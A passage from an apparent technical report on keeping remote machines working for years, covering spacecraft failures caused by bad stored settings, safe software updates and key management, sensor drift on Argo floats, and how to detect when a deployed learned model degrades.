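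The engineers used an old simulation to calculate where the antenna would point if the computer read battery settings as angles. They found that it would point toward Earth only by chance, on particular days. Station staff had to enter commands by hand, at most 24 at a time and at two minutes each, because NASA had retired the computers that used to do it. By February 1983, new software let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes, but nothing worked. NASA ended the mission in March, though it had expected the lander to run until 1994.

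In January 1982, engineers had given the lander a backup program that would transmit on its own if no command arrived from Earth for about two months. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced a plan to listen for that signal on 5 May. But the lander could transmit only through the antenna it was no longer pointing correctly, so the backup depended on the same settings as normal communication.

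Mars Global Surveyor was lost after ten years in space, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna setting on the orbiter's two redundant control systems and typed it with slightly different precision each time. The difference was harmless, but it showed up in a later memory readout, and in June 2006 the team tried to remove it but sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This error disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction the main antenna would point in an emergency.

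The corrupted settings had no effect for five months, until a routine command on 2 November 2006 drove a solar panel against its stop. The orbiter's fault protection registered the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation that left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery couldn't carry the whole load, and both were flat within about 12 hours. In a 13-minute contact just after the panel hit its stop, the controllers saw alarms about the panel but no sign of immediate danger. The second corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so about two hours later they could not pick up the normal signal or see that the batteries were failing.

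The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. The mission was in its fourth extension, with a reduced budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, lasted 38 days. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, explains that the satellite extended a long boom after launch, which changed its balance, so the thrusters needed new control settings. The operating plan didn't include this task. An employee of a support company had to copy numbers from one software tool to another and enter the negative ones as positive, but was doing this for the first time without a manual and left the minus signs in. A colleague asked aloud for a simulator run without explaining that it was needed to check the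 new settings, and nobody verified them. JAXA didn't notice the missing check and had the settings sent on 28 February 2016.

They did no harm until the satellite used its thrusters to control its orientation. On 26 March, a problem with a star tracker, a camera that finds orientation from the stars, led Hitomi's software to calculate that the satellite was turning at 21.7 degrees per hour when it was still. Its wheels tried to counter this motion and set the satellite turning. A Sun sensor could have revealed the mistake, but the designers had chosen not to use it to check the calculation, to avoid unnecessary interruptions to observing. After about six hours, with the wheels near their limit, the satellite switched to its thruster-based safe mode. The thrusters pushed in the same direction whichever way the software commanded the satellite to turn. Hitomi spun faster until its solar panels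 broke off, which JAXA calculated would happen at around 150 degrees per second.

A second slot and a watchdog that covered only the program would not have saved Viking 1, Mars Global Surveyor or Hitomi. Viking 1 might have survived if it had restored its old settings after a week without contact. The other two kept working normally for weeks or months with the bad settings on board, so they would have passed any confirmation test. Mars Global Surveyor's team could have caught the mistake by reading back the memory after the June correction and comparing every address with its intended contents. Hitomi's operators needed to run safe mode in the simulator with the new settings. That test is worth repeating after every update, because safe mode rarely runs and matters most when something else has already failed.

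### The repair of Voyager 1

In November 2023, hardware failed on Voyager 1, and its engineers had to change the software to work around the damage. The probe could still receive commands, but the data it sent back were unreadable. Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) traces the fault to a single failed chip, which had corrupted about 3% of the memory in the computer that prepares data for transmission.

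No free stretch of memory was large enough for all the affected code. As the National Academies' *Keeping Voyager Alive* (2026) describes, the team divided the code, moved the pieces to other locations, and corrected every instruction that referred to the old addresses. They began with the code for engineering data, which would show whether the method worked, and received readable data on 20 April 2024. They moved the code for science data only after that.

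The team had no backup slot, but the uplink still worked because the failed computer handled outgoing data. The probe was otherwise stable, and the engineers did not need to hurry. Mars Global Surveyor's team, by contrast, received telemetry during only one short contact after the fault, and the batteries were flat within about 12 hours. That team would not have had time for such a method even if it had known what was wrong.

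Voyager 1 later fell silent on 18 and 19 October 2026, but its signal returned before engineers had sent any commands to fix it. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the fault protection had switched on the backups, as programmed. On the data fault that began in November, Foust reports that Dodd, the project manager, noted the probe's strong signal and was confident that data would return soon.

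### How often to update

Suppose that each update has a 0.5% chance of losing the machine. The chance of surviving one update is 0.995, and the chance of surviving 120 monthly updates over ten years is 0.995 multiplied by itself 120 times:

chance of loss = 1 − 0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 45%

Now add a recovery slot that works 99% of the time. An update loses the machine only if both the update and the recovery fail, which has a probability of 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005:

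chance of loss = 1 − 0.99995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Updating less often also reduces the risk, but it leaves flaws unfixed for longer. In the table, we assume that people discover twelve flaws a year and that a fix is ready for the next scheduled update, so a known flaw stays unfixed for half the interval on average.

| Schedule | Updates in ten years | Chance of loss, no recovery slot | Chance of loss, with slot | Average number of open flaws |
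|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 120 | 45% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Every three months | 40 | 18% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Yearly | 10 | 5% | 0.05% | 6 |

Monthly updates are worth the risk only if open flaws are dangerous enough. Moving from yearly to monthly updates adds 110 updates over ten years and, without a recovery slot, about 110 × 0.005 = 0.55 expected losses. It also leaves 5.5 fewer flaws open on average, or 55 fewer flaw-years over the decade. Monthly updates are therefore safer only if an open flaw has more than about a 1% chance per year of causing the loss of the machine (0.55 ÷ 55). With a recovery slot, that threshold falls to 0.01%.

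Few flaws in a satellite's software are likely to pose a risk as high as 1% a year, because attackers can't reach most of them. An operator should probably patch rarely, and only for flaws that an attacker could exploit, unless the satellite has a working recovery slot, which lets the operator patch much more freely.

The numbers are invented, and the model is optimistic in two ways. It treats recoveries as independent, each with a 99% chance of success, although a fault in the recovery program itself would make every recovery fail. More seriously, it assumes that a bad update fails at once, while the machine can still roll back. Suppose one in ten dangerous updates instead fails only after the operator has confirmed it, as happened on Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi. The slot doesn't help with these, and the chance of losing the machine over 120 updates rises from 0.6% to about 6%. Most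 of the risk then comes from delayed failures, which operators have to prevent through testing and memory readouts before they confirm an update.

### When rollback restores an old flaw

The old version in the second slot still has the flaw that the update fixed. An attacker who can make the new version crash repeatedly could force a rollback and then exploit the old one. An attacker might also record a genuine signed update and resend it years later.

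The second attack is easier to stop. The machine stores the number of the newest release it has confirmed and rejects any release with a lower number that arrives by radio. SUIT manifests include an increasing sequence number for this purpose. The machine can still go back to the copy in its own second slot. If the operator wants older code back, engineers can sign it again under a higher number.

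To deal with forced rollbacks, the operator can update the second slot too, but only after the new version has run long enough to give some confidence in it. Updating both slots immediately would put any undiscovered bug in both. Another option is a third, very small program in read-only memory that only keeps the machine pointed at the Sun, runs the radio, and accepts signed updates. This program can never be patched, but it has far fewer functions that could contain a flaw. If memory allows, it is best to use both methods, with the small program as the last resort.

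### When security locks out the owner

A machine that accepts only authenticated commands will reject its owner's commands if something goes wrong with the authentication. Radiation can corrupt a stored key. The message counter, which rises with each command so that nobody can replay an old one, may differ between the machine and the ground. Clocks are another weak point. Uptane requires each unit to have a secure source of time because its signed records expire. Without one, an attacker could keep sending a machine old records to hide a new update. But a spacecraft's clock may reset to zero when it enters safe mode.

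Some spacecraft avoid these lockouts by using a backup receiver with fewer checks in safe mode, but this gives an attacker a reason to push the machine into safe mode. A better approach is to keep several copies of each key on the machine and use the value that most copies share. The machine can also keep its message counter in memory that survives a restart, and accept any higher number within a generous range, so that losing a few commands doesn't make it reject later ones. Recovery commands should not depend on a clock.

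For the worst case, builders can install a separate recovery key in read-only memory before launch, and the owner can keep its counterpart offline. After several weeks without a valid command, the machine also accepts the recovery key, but only for a few commands, such as restarting the radio, loading new keys or accepting a signed program. It never accepts a command without a key. The delay must be short enough that the batteries and orbit will outlast it.

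Operators also need to replace old or stolen keys by radio. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, through which space agencies agree on common formats, has a standard procedure for this. Before launch, the builders install master keys used only to protect other keys. To replace a working key, the operator encrypts a new one with a master key and sends it to the machine. The machine stores it beside the old key, and both sides test it before the operator activates it and retires the old one. If the machine deleted the old key before this test, a single transmission error could lock the operator out.

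Uptane handles the same change by requiring the list of new trusted keys to carry enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, so a thief with one old key can't take over if the rules require two. Neither method helps if a thief gets every master key or enough of the old signing keys. It is therefore sensible to launch with several spare keys and store their counterparts in different places on Earth.

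### What the rules require

NASA-STD-1006, first published in 2019, requires NASA's own programmes and projects to encrypt the command link and at least authenticate commands on any backup link. An unprotected safe-mode receiver would therefore break the rule. The standard binds a commercial satellite operator only if a contract with NASA includes it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws in a product for at least five years, or for less if the product won't last that long. They must take longer expected use into account when setting this period. They must also separate security fixes from new features where technically possible, which helps remote operators because smaller updates are easier to test. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, except for products made only for defence and those in some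 sectors with their own rules. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has no general exemption for remote equipment, so it should cover an ocean float, a seabed instrument or a satellite radio that a company sells in the EU. An agency that builds a satellite for its own use probably falls outside the Act because it isn't selling the satellite. The Act's five-year minimum support period matches the battery life of an Argo float fairly well, but it is only a third of the life of a 15-year satellite. Operators of long missions should therefore write a longer support period into the purchase contract. The Act also requires a way to reset a product to its original state. On a ten-year-old machine, that state would contain every flaw discovered since launch, so designers need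 to make sure a reset doesn't undo the security patches.

The proposed EU Space Act would directly regulate satellites and their ground systems. The European Commission presented it in June 2025, and it was still a proposal in late 2026. It would cover European operators and foreign ones that provide space services in the EU, but exempt systems used only for defence or national security. The Commission's text would require operators to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a mission, and would apply from 2030. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the requirements and the date. The Act would affect floats and polar stations only where they depend on satellites it covers.

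### Could a proof secure the recovery program?

Everything described so far depends on the boot loader and the recovery program working, often after years without use. Tests can try only some of the situations these programs might face. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property in every situation the proof covers, and a computer checks each step.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, as Anthropic notes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In the project it describes, Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. One proof covers a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor with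 a published design. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A recovery program is a good candidate for formal verification because it is small and its job is easy to state. Suppose it manages two software slots, each empty, untested, on trial or confirmed, and records which slot is active and how many times, from zero to three, it has tried to start. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 128 combinations. A computer can examine every one, with a power failure at every step, and check that the program never erases the last working version. It would be harder to prove that no malformed radio message can make the program write outside its allotted memory.

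But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. Hitomi's control software may have done exactly what its designers specified, using numbers that had the wrong sign. According to JAXA's report, all of those numbers should have been positive, so a rule rejecting negative values would have caught the mistake. If somebody had thought of that rule, a proof could have guaranteed that no update bypassed it. Proofs also assume that the processor works as documented, which is doubtful after ten years of radiation. If the processor is old or rare, engineers may have to write a mathematical description of it before they can prove anything about its software.

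In the earlier example, where one in ten dangerous updates fails late, raising the recovery program's reliability from 99% to 99.9% would reduce the ten-year chance of loss only from 6.3% to 5.9%. The proof is probably still worth having for a new machine, now that it costs much less, because it also protects against attackers who send malformed messages. But an operator who wants to avoid a loss like that of Mars Global Surveyor would gain more from checking every stored setting that safe mode uses.

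## Why a model's performance falls after deployment

A learned model's performance can fall even if nobody attacks it and every update installs correctly, because its weights stay fixed while the data it receives change. Engineers call a change from the training data a distribution shift. A shift may or may not cause degradation, which is a measured loss of performance at the task. Operators usually notice the shift first. Telemetry can show that a camera's images have become darker, but measuring degradation requires correct answers to compare with the model's.

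### Three kinds of shift

X is a model's input and Y is the correct answer. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, P(Y) describes how often each answer is the correct one, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The subscript 0 marks the training data, and 1 marks the data in operation.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input does not:

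P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), but P₀(Y|X) = P₁(Y|X)

This shift occurs, for example, when a satellite's cloud detector was trained mostly on summer images and winter then brings snow. Snowy images become more common, but the correct label for any given image, cloud or no cloud, stays the same.

In prior shift, the correct answers occur in new proportions, while the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before:

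P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y), but P₀(X|Y) = P₁(X|Y)

Wildfires become rarer in the wet season, for example, but a burning forest looks the same from orbit.

In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes:

P₀(Y|X) ≠ P₁(Y|X)

Suppose a rover's fault detector monitors the current in a wheel motor. In the first year, a current of 2 amperes on flat ground means the wheel has jammed. Six years later, worn bearings may have made 2 amperes normal.

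Prior shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. When fires become rarer, an ambiguous bright spot is less likely to be a fire. Engineers therefore tend to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes that the new frequency of events can't explain. The repair depends on the type of shift. After a prior shift, it may be enough to adjust the score at which the model raises an alarm. After a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but the model needs more examples of the inputs that have become common. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, and retraining on them would teach the model the same mistake.

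Any of these shifts can also be harmless. A cloud detector might get 2% of ocean images wrong and 12% of snowy ones. If 90% of its images show ocean and 10% show snow, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If half the images show snow, the rate rises to 7%. If every image shows ocean, the rate falls to 2%, so this shift improves the model's results.

### The same detector when events become rarer

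Prior shift can make a detector much less useful while it works exactly as well as before on each kind of image. Suppose that a wildfire detector has a recall of 90%, which means that it finds 90% of real fires, and that it wrongly flags 5% of images without fire. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. If fires appear in a share p of all images, then:

precision = (0.90 × p) ÷ (0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

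| Out of 10,000 images | Fires in 10% of images | Fires in 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with fire | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fires found | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy over all images | 94.5% | 95.0% |

If the satellite sends home only the images it flags, 85% of them now show no fire. An operator who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem, because accuracy rises slightly when most images show no fire and are easy to classify. Restoring precision to 67% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% with no loss of recall. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the detector miss more fires.

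Engineers often test fault detectors before launch on data with many staged faults, because a realistic test would contain almost none. If the machine rarely breaks, the detector's precision will be far lower in operation than in those tests, because a larger share of its alarms will be false.

### Seasons, wear and the first real data

Seasons change both the model's inputs and how often events occur, but these changes repeat each year, so training data that cover a full year include most of the next year's conditions. New places are harder to prepare for. A rover that drives onto unfamiliar rock, or a float that drifts into another current, may never return to conditions like those in its training data.

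An ageing sensor changes the data even when the surroundings stay the same. Years of radiation make a camera's pixels produce more signal in the dark, which adds a fixed pattern of noise to every image. The correct label for a cloud in the image doesn't change, so this is mainly covariate shift. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, the same reading corresponds to a lower real temperature, which is concept shift for any model that relies on the thermometer.

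Wear in other parts of the machine, such as the rover's bearings, also changes its normal readings, and telemetry from ESA spacecraft drifts over the years too. Engineers can retrain a fault detector on recent data to account for these changes, but those data may include the slow start of a real failure, which the detector would then learn to ignore.

A model's training data can differ from its real inputs from the first day, because operators often can't collect representative data until the machine is in operation (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, 2025). Their employer, the Canadian company Mission Control, trained models for a small satellite called Persistence on images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites, which carry a different camera. Before launch, the team tested the models on a small set of images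 from another satellite with the same type of camera as Persistence. Such a test can expose a problem with the camera, but the first real images may still differ in noise or atmospheric conditions. The cloud detector on SpIRIT, an Australian satellite, gave weak first results.

The launch gap does not grow with time, and retraining on the first real images can remove much of it. An operator who compares a model's third-year results with its pre-launch test score would wrongly count this gap as ageing. Taking the baseline from the first weeks of operation avoids this error.

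### How salinity sensors drift on Argo floats

The best long record of how sensors age where no one can reach them comes from the Argo ocean floats, whose salinity errors scientists have tracked for more than 20 years. A float measures how well seawater conducts electricity in a small cell, and salinity is calculated from that conductivity, temperature and pressure. Typical seawater has a salinity of about 35 practical salinity units (psu), roughly 35 grams of salt per kilogram. Argo expects its salinity data to be accurate to 0.01 psu, so an error of one part in 3,500 reaches that limit. Contamination or a physical change in the cell can easily cause a larger error.

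In Argo's early years, the usual problem was fresh drift, in which the salinity sensor reads too low. Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023), in *Argo salinity*, found correctable fresh drift in about 28% of the profiles (sets of measurements from a single ascent) from 2001–2002. Most of it came from contamination while floats were at the surface transmitting data. It became rarer at about the time floats began to use Iridium, which requires much less time at the surface.

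Salty drift then became more common and peaked at about 17% of profiles in 2017–2018. Scientists don't know most of its physical causes, but they traced one to the material that encapsulates the cell, which deteriorated early in sensors that Sea-Bird made from 2015 onwards. Sea-Bird (2020) reports that it changed its manufacturing in October 2018. It also analysed older sensors and found that some had always drifted salty.

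Ordinary sensor drift is fairly easy to correct because it is slow and roughly linear. Sea-Bird says the faulty sensors did not drift this way. Argo describes their drift as starting unusually early in a float's life and very quickly becoming impossible to correct.

The share of floats affected depends heavily on when Sea-Bird made the sensor. Argo (2021) warned data users that in some batches, more than half of the floats had drifted salty by the end of their second year. The Argo Steering Team (2025) heard in April that 220 floats from the recalled range of serial numbers had this abrupt drift. The range contains 771 numbers, so the fault had appeared in at least 28% of the sensors that Argo deployed from it. Among 3,045 floats with later sensors, 34 had the drift, or about 1%. That share will probably grow, because many of the later sensors have spent less time in the water, but the manufacturing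 change clearly helped.

Sensors from a bad batch also drift in the same direction, so averaging many floats doesn't cancel the error. Two sensors from one batch on the same machine could agree while both are wrong. The effect was large enough to distort global maps. Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* summarises work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that most of the salinity products they examined showed an unrealistic rise in the ocean's average salinity. If real, the extra salt would have lowered sea level by about 1 millimetre a year.

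### Correcting a sensor that nobody can recover

Argo corrects its data on land, in two stages set out in *Argo Quality Control Manual for CTD and Trajectory Data* (Wong, Keeley and Carval, 2025). Automatic checks first remove obvious errors from new data. Experts later examine each float's record for drift, using a method that Wong, Gilson and Cabanes describe in detail.

The experts use a program to estimate the salinity that the float should have measured along its path. The program uses measurements from other floats whose sensors have proved reliable and from well-calibrated instruments that research ships have lowered nearby. It compares water at the same temperature instead of the same depth, because layers of water move up and down. It selects the ten temperatures at which salinity varies least, which are usually found in deep water.

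For each profile, the program then calculates a factor r that brings the float's conductivity as close as possible to the reference:

corrected conductivity = r × measured conductivity

If the float gives a salinity of 34.73 psu where the reference predicts 34.70, r will be slightly below 1 and lower the result by about 0.03. A single profile may differ from the reference simply because the float crossed an eddy, so the program fits connected straight lines through the values from many profiles. An operator has to judge whether the remaining trend is sensor drift or a real change in the ocean. Judging this requires a long record, and corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement. In the meantime, some data centres apply a float's most recent correction to its new profiles.

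About 90% of the corrections are smaller than 0.03 psu. When the error exceeds 0.05, the sensor usually shows damage that no correction can undo, and the experts mark the data as bad. As of April 2022, the profiles collected since the programme began divided as follows:

| Result of the examination | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|
| Good, with no correction needed | about 54% |
| Salty drift, corrected | about 10% |
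| Fresh drift, corrected | about 4% |
| Unusable because of drift or another fault | about 12% |
| Still waiting | about 20% |

The Argo Steering Team's more recent figures put the peak in lost profiles near 18%, in 2021–2022, with a slow decline since.

Wong and colleagues checked the corrected data against nearby ship measurements. The average difference was only 0.0003 psu, and 64% of the comparisons agreed to within 0.01. However, only about a fifth of the corrected profiles had a ship measurement close enough to use, and the experts had relied on the same collection of ship data to make the corrections. The test shows that the method has little overall bias where references exist, but it is weaker evidence for remote regions, where a float is most likely to be the only instrument.

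The method works because deep water changes so slowly that it can serve as a standard. Satellite operators similarly use the Moon and stable deserts to check their cameras. A worn bearing or an old battery has no such outside standard. A correction that takes a year also comes too late for a model that must steer or raise an alarm immediately, so engineers who put such a model on a machine with drifting sensors need a faster estimate, even if it is rougher.

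### When radiation changes the model itself

Radiation can make a model fail even when its input data stay the same. A charged particle may flip a bit in memory. If that bit belongs to a stored weight, the model uses the wrong weight for every later answer until the machine overwrites it. A flip during a calculation may spoil one answer or crash the program. The machine should repair a flipped weight by reloading the weights from a copy whose digest is still correct, not by retraining on new data.

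Researchers have paid little attention to how radiation affects learned models on satellites. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2018 to 2023 on learned models for satellites in Earth orbit. Of these, 29 never mentioned radiation, and only three tested a way to make a model more resistant to natural hazards in space. Seven reported results from orbit but had no radiation-free comparison, so they could not show how much harm radiation had done. These proportions are rough because the reviewers found most of the papers by following citations from two popular ones and knowingly left out at least one detailed study that used a real radiation beam.

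The team also ran its own simulation. It trained three cloud detectors, each about 89% accurate on average, then flipped one randomly chosen bit in the weights of a single layer, repeating this 19,800 times. Most flips had a negligible effect. The harmful ones were mainly in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its size. One flip multiplied a weight by 2³², from about 12.4 to about 53 billion. Such flips did the most damage in the first and last layers.

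In an earlier experiment by Haser and Förstner, 700 bit flips reduced a model that recognises handwritten digits to guessing. The spacecraft engineers who advised Lange and colleagues considered that many flips unlikely. But a machine that runs for years without reloading its weights could accumulate many flips, and the newer simulation tested only one at a time, on 50 images. Many onboard models store their weights as small whole numbers to save memory. These numbers have no exponent, so one flip can't enlarge a weight a billionfold.

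Lange and colleagues then simulated radiation damage to the camera. Bright "hot" pixels had a fairly mild effect, while dark-current noise and streaks lowered the detectors' performance more as they became stronger.

In a newer test, described in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google Research put one of its Trillium AI chips in a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly after a dose of 2,000 rad, nearly three times what Google expects a shielded chip to receive during five years in low Earth orbit. The accumulated dose caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested. This suggests that a modern commercial chip can last for a five-year mission in low Earth orbit. The test doesn't establish how often a bit flip would change a model's answer, and a probe near Jupiter would face much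 stronger radiation.

### How often models get worse with time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. Performance degraded over time in 91% of cases, which is the figure people quote most often. It does not measure how much performance fell. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long period and then failed abruptly.

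The choice of test data can hide a model's decline after deployment. In *TabReD* (2025), Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets from industry and compared testing on randomly selected records with testing only on records from after the training period. The models ranked differently under the two methods, so a team that uses a random test to pick a model for a ten-year mission may pick the wrong one. Mission Control's checks for Persistence avoid this by splitting the data into blocks that represent successive periods, training on the earlier blocks and testing on the next.

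These results apply only partly to remote machines. People change prices, hospital procedures and travel habits, whereas clouds and rocks are probably steadier. But unlike a hospital scanner, a satellite's camera can't be serviced as it ages. Argo's record also suggests that drift depends on the particular hardware, since it affected about 1% of floats with newer sensors and more than half in the worst batches. The 91% is therefore a good reason to expect some decline, but it can't reliably predict how soon a given satellite will need a new model.

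Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned a more direct test on Persistence. They would compare repeatedly retrained models with models left as they were before launch, over one year in orbit. A year covers every season but is too short to show much of the wear that a camera accumulates over ten years.

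## Detecting degradation when correct answers are scarce

Measuring a model's accuracy requires labels, which are hard to get for images taken in orbit. The satellite has to store each image and send it down, and then an expert has to label it. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma et al., 2022) lists storage, narrow downlinks and the cost of experts among the main obstacles to keeping a satellite's model accurate.

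Suppose an image is 150 kilobytes and the downlink carries 9,600 bits per second, so each image takes 125 seconds to send. If the model is right about 90% of the time, 100 randomly chosen labelled images measure its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 images to within about 3. Sending 400 images takes 50,000 seconds, or about 83 ten-minute passes, and the season may change before the last one arrives.

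Choosing images carefully reduces the labelling needed for retraining. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on simulated pictures of a spacecraft, using an algorithm that picks a varied set of unfamiliar images to label. Labelling only half the images this way worked about as well as labelling all of them. But a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images understates its overall accuracy, so an operator who wants to measure overall accuracy also needs to label some images picked at random.

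Because labels are scarce, most monitors don't use them. They track changes in the model's inputs, outputs or internal calculations, and each of these methods can miss a serious failure.

### Tests on inputs

An input test compares recent data with a reference set from when the model worked well. The simplest version tracks averages, such as the mean brightness of each day's images. A more thorough version trains a small classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing, the two sets differ.

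The easiest check uses the machine's ordinary telemetry. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a system that finds runways for landing aircraft. Their paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treats operating conditions as a separate thing to monitor. A satellite could similarly stop relying on its cloud detector whenever the camera is colder than it was in any test.

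None of these tests measures how well the model performs, so they can raise an alarm over a harmless change, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. They also miss concept shift, because the inputs look the same.

The sensitivity of monitors that work without labels depends heavily on the data. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared several monitors on data where models were known to do worse, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The classifier test raised an alarm 98% of the time when given 50 patient records from unfamiliar hospitals, but only 4% of the time, no better than chance, when given 50 everyday photographs from a newly collected version of a standard test set.

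### Estimates from the model's outputs

Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest is the model's confidence. If the confidence averages 90%, the model should be right about 90% of the time. But many models stay just as confident on unfamiliar data while making more mistakes.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a better estimate that is almost as simple. Before launch, engineers measure the model's error on labelled images that it did not train on. If the error is 8%, they find the level that the model's confidence falls below on 8% of those images, say 0.7. If the model's confidence in operation is below 0.7 on 20% of new images, the estimated error is 20%.

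On a set of satellite photographs, this method's estimates were off by 2.7 percentage points on average. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 12.8 points, even after confidence was corrected using the original data. The method did much worse when familiar classes contained kinds of objects missing from the training data, and its estimates were off by 18 to 20 points in the hardest of these tests.

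### Why no estimate works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even perfect knowledge of the training distribution P₀(X, Y) and the distribution of new inputs P₁(X) does not determine P₁(Y|X), which describes how the new inputs relate to the correct answers. Calculating the accuracy of an arbitrary model requires a further assumption that determines P₁(Y|X).

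Suppose a fire detector raises an alarm for every image with a bright spot. Half of its training images contained fire. Bright spots appeared in 90% of the images with fire and 30% of those without, so the detector's accuracy was 80%. Overall, 60% of the training images had a bright spot, but in operation only 36% do. This could be a prior shift, in which fires have become rarer, or a covariate shift, in which the mix of images has changed but a bright spot is as likely as before to be a fire.

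| Out of 1,000 new images | Prior shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a bright spot | 360 | 360 |
| Fires among them | 90 | 270 |
| Fires without a bright spot, which the detector misses | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 75% |

The inputs, outputs and confidences are identical in both columns, so the operator cannot determine from them alone which column is correct. Labels for 20 randomly chosen alarms would probably be enough, because about 5 would be real fires under prior shift and about 15 under covariate shift.

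Every label-free estimate depends on an assumption that the operator needs to know. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, has stayed the same. The paper instead studies cases where the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time. An ageing camera over a new region would be such a case.

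### Newer estimates and their assumptions

A radar experiment published in November 2026 shows that a detector's confidence can be a badly misleading guide to its performance. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 hourly recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in conditions from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and tested every detector on the other 70. To stop the many easy cases from hiding the hard ones, they averaged the estimation errors separately for each range of true error and then combined the averages. By this measure, five confidence-based methods were off by 27 to 32 percentage points. Their estimates were worst when the detector was performing badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

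The team's own two methods were off by about 4 and 2 points. Both calculate how much probability would have to move between classes for the detector's outputs to match the class proportions of the training data. If 30% of the training examples were targets and the detector now classifies almost everything as "sea", a lot of probability has to move, so the estimated error is high.

This assumes that the true proportions have stayed about the same. That was plausible in the experiment, where the targets included two fixed steel buoys and a simulated object the researchers added to the recordings. It would be a poor assumption for wildfires. If fires fell from 10% of images to 1%, even a perfect and fully confident detector would appear to have an error of about 9%. The method is worth trying on machines whose targets stay in view, but it shouldn't be the only monitor for rare events.

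D3M, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, uses disagreement between models instead. It trains the network's last layer as a range of plausible weights, so the monitor can draw many slightly different models from it. The monitor measures how often each one disagrees with the main model on a batch of inputs and keeps the highest rate. Before deployment, engineers repeat this on many batches of familiar data to establish the normal rates. In operation, a rate higher than, say, 90% of those reference rates raises an alarm. The machine doesn't have to store the training data or retrain anything, which suits a small onboard computer.

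With 50 of the newly collected photographs, D3M detected the decline 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the classifier test. But on the hospital records it detected the decline 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the classifier test, and its results varied widely between runs. D3M can also miss mistakes that all the variants make, and the variants probably share many mistakes because they differ only in the last layer.

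Methods based on confidence, disagreement or output proportions all take their evidence from the model that may be failing. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a common weakness and adds a large, general-purpose model as an outside source of evidence. Such a model may be too big to run on a satellite. An operator could run it on the ground, but only on images the satellite has sent.

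### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection checks each input separately. It is meant to flag an image unlike anything in the training data, so that the machine can discard the model's answer or save the image for an expert. One common approach uses the model's features, which are the numbers its last internal layer calculates from an image. Engineers record where the training images fall in this feature space, and the detector measures how far a new image is from them. Another approach flags images on which the model has low confidence.

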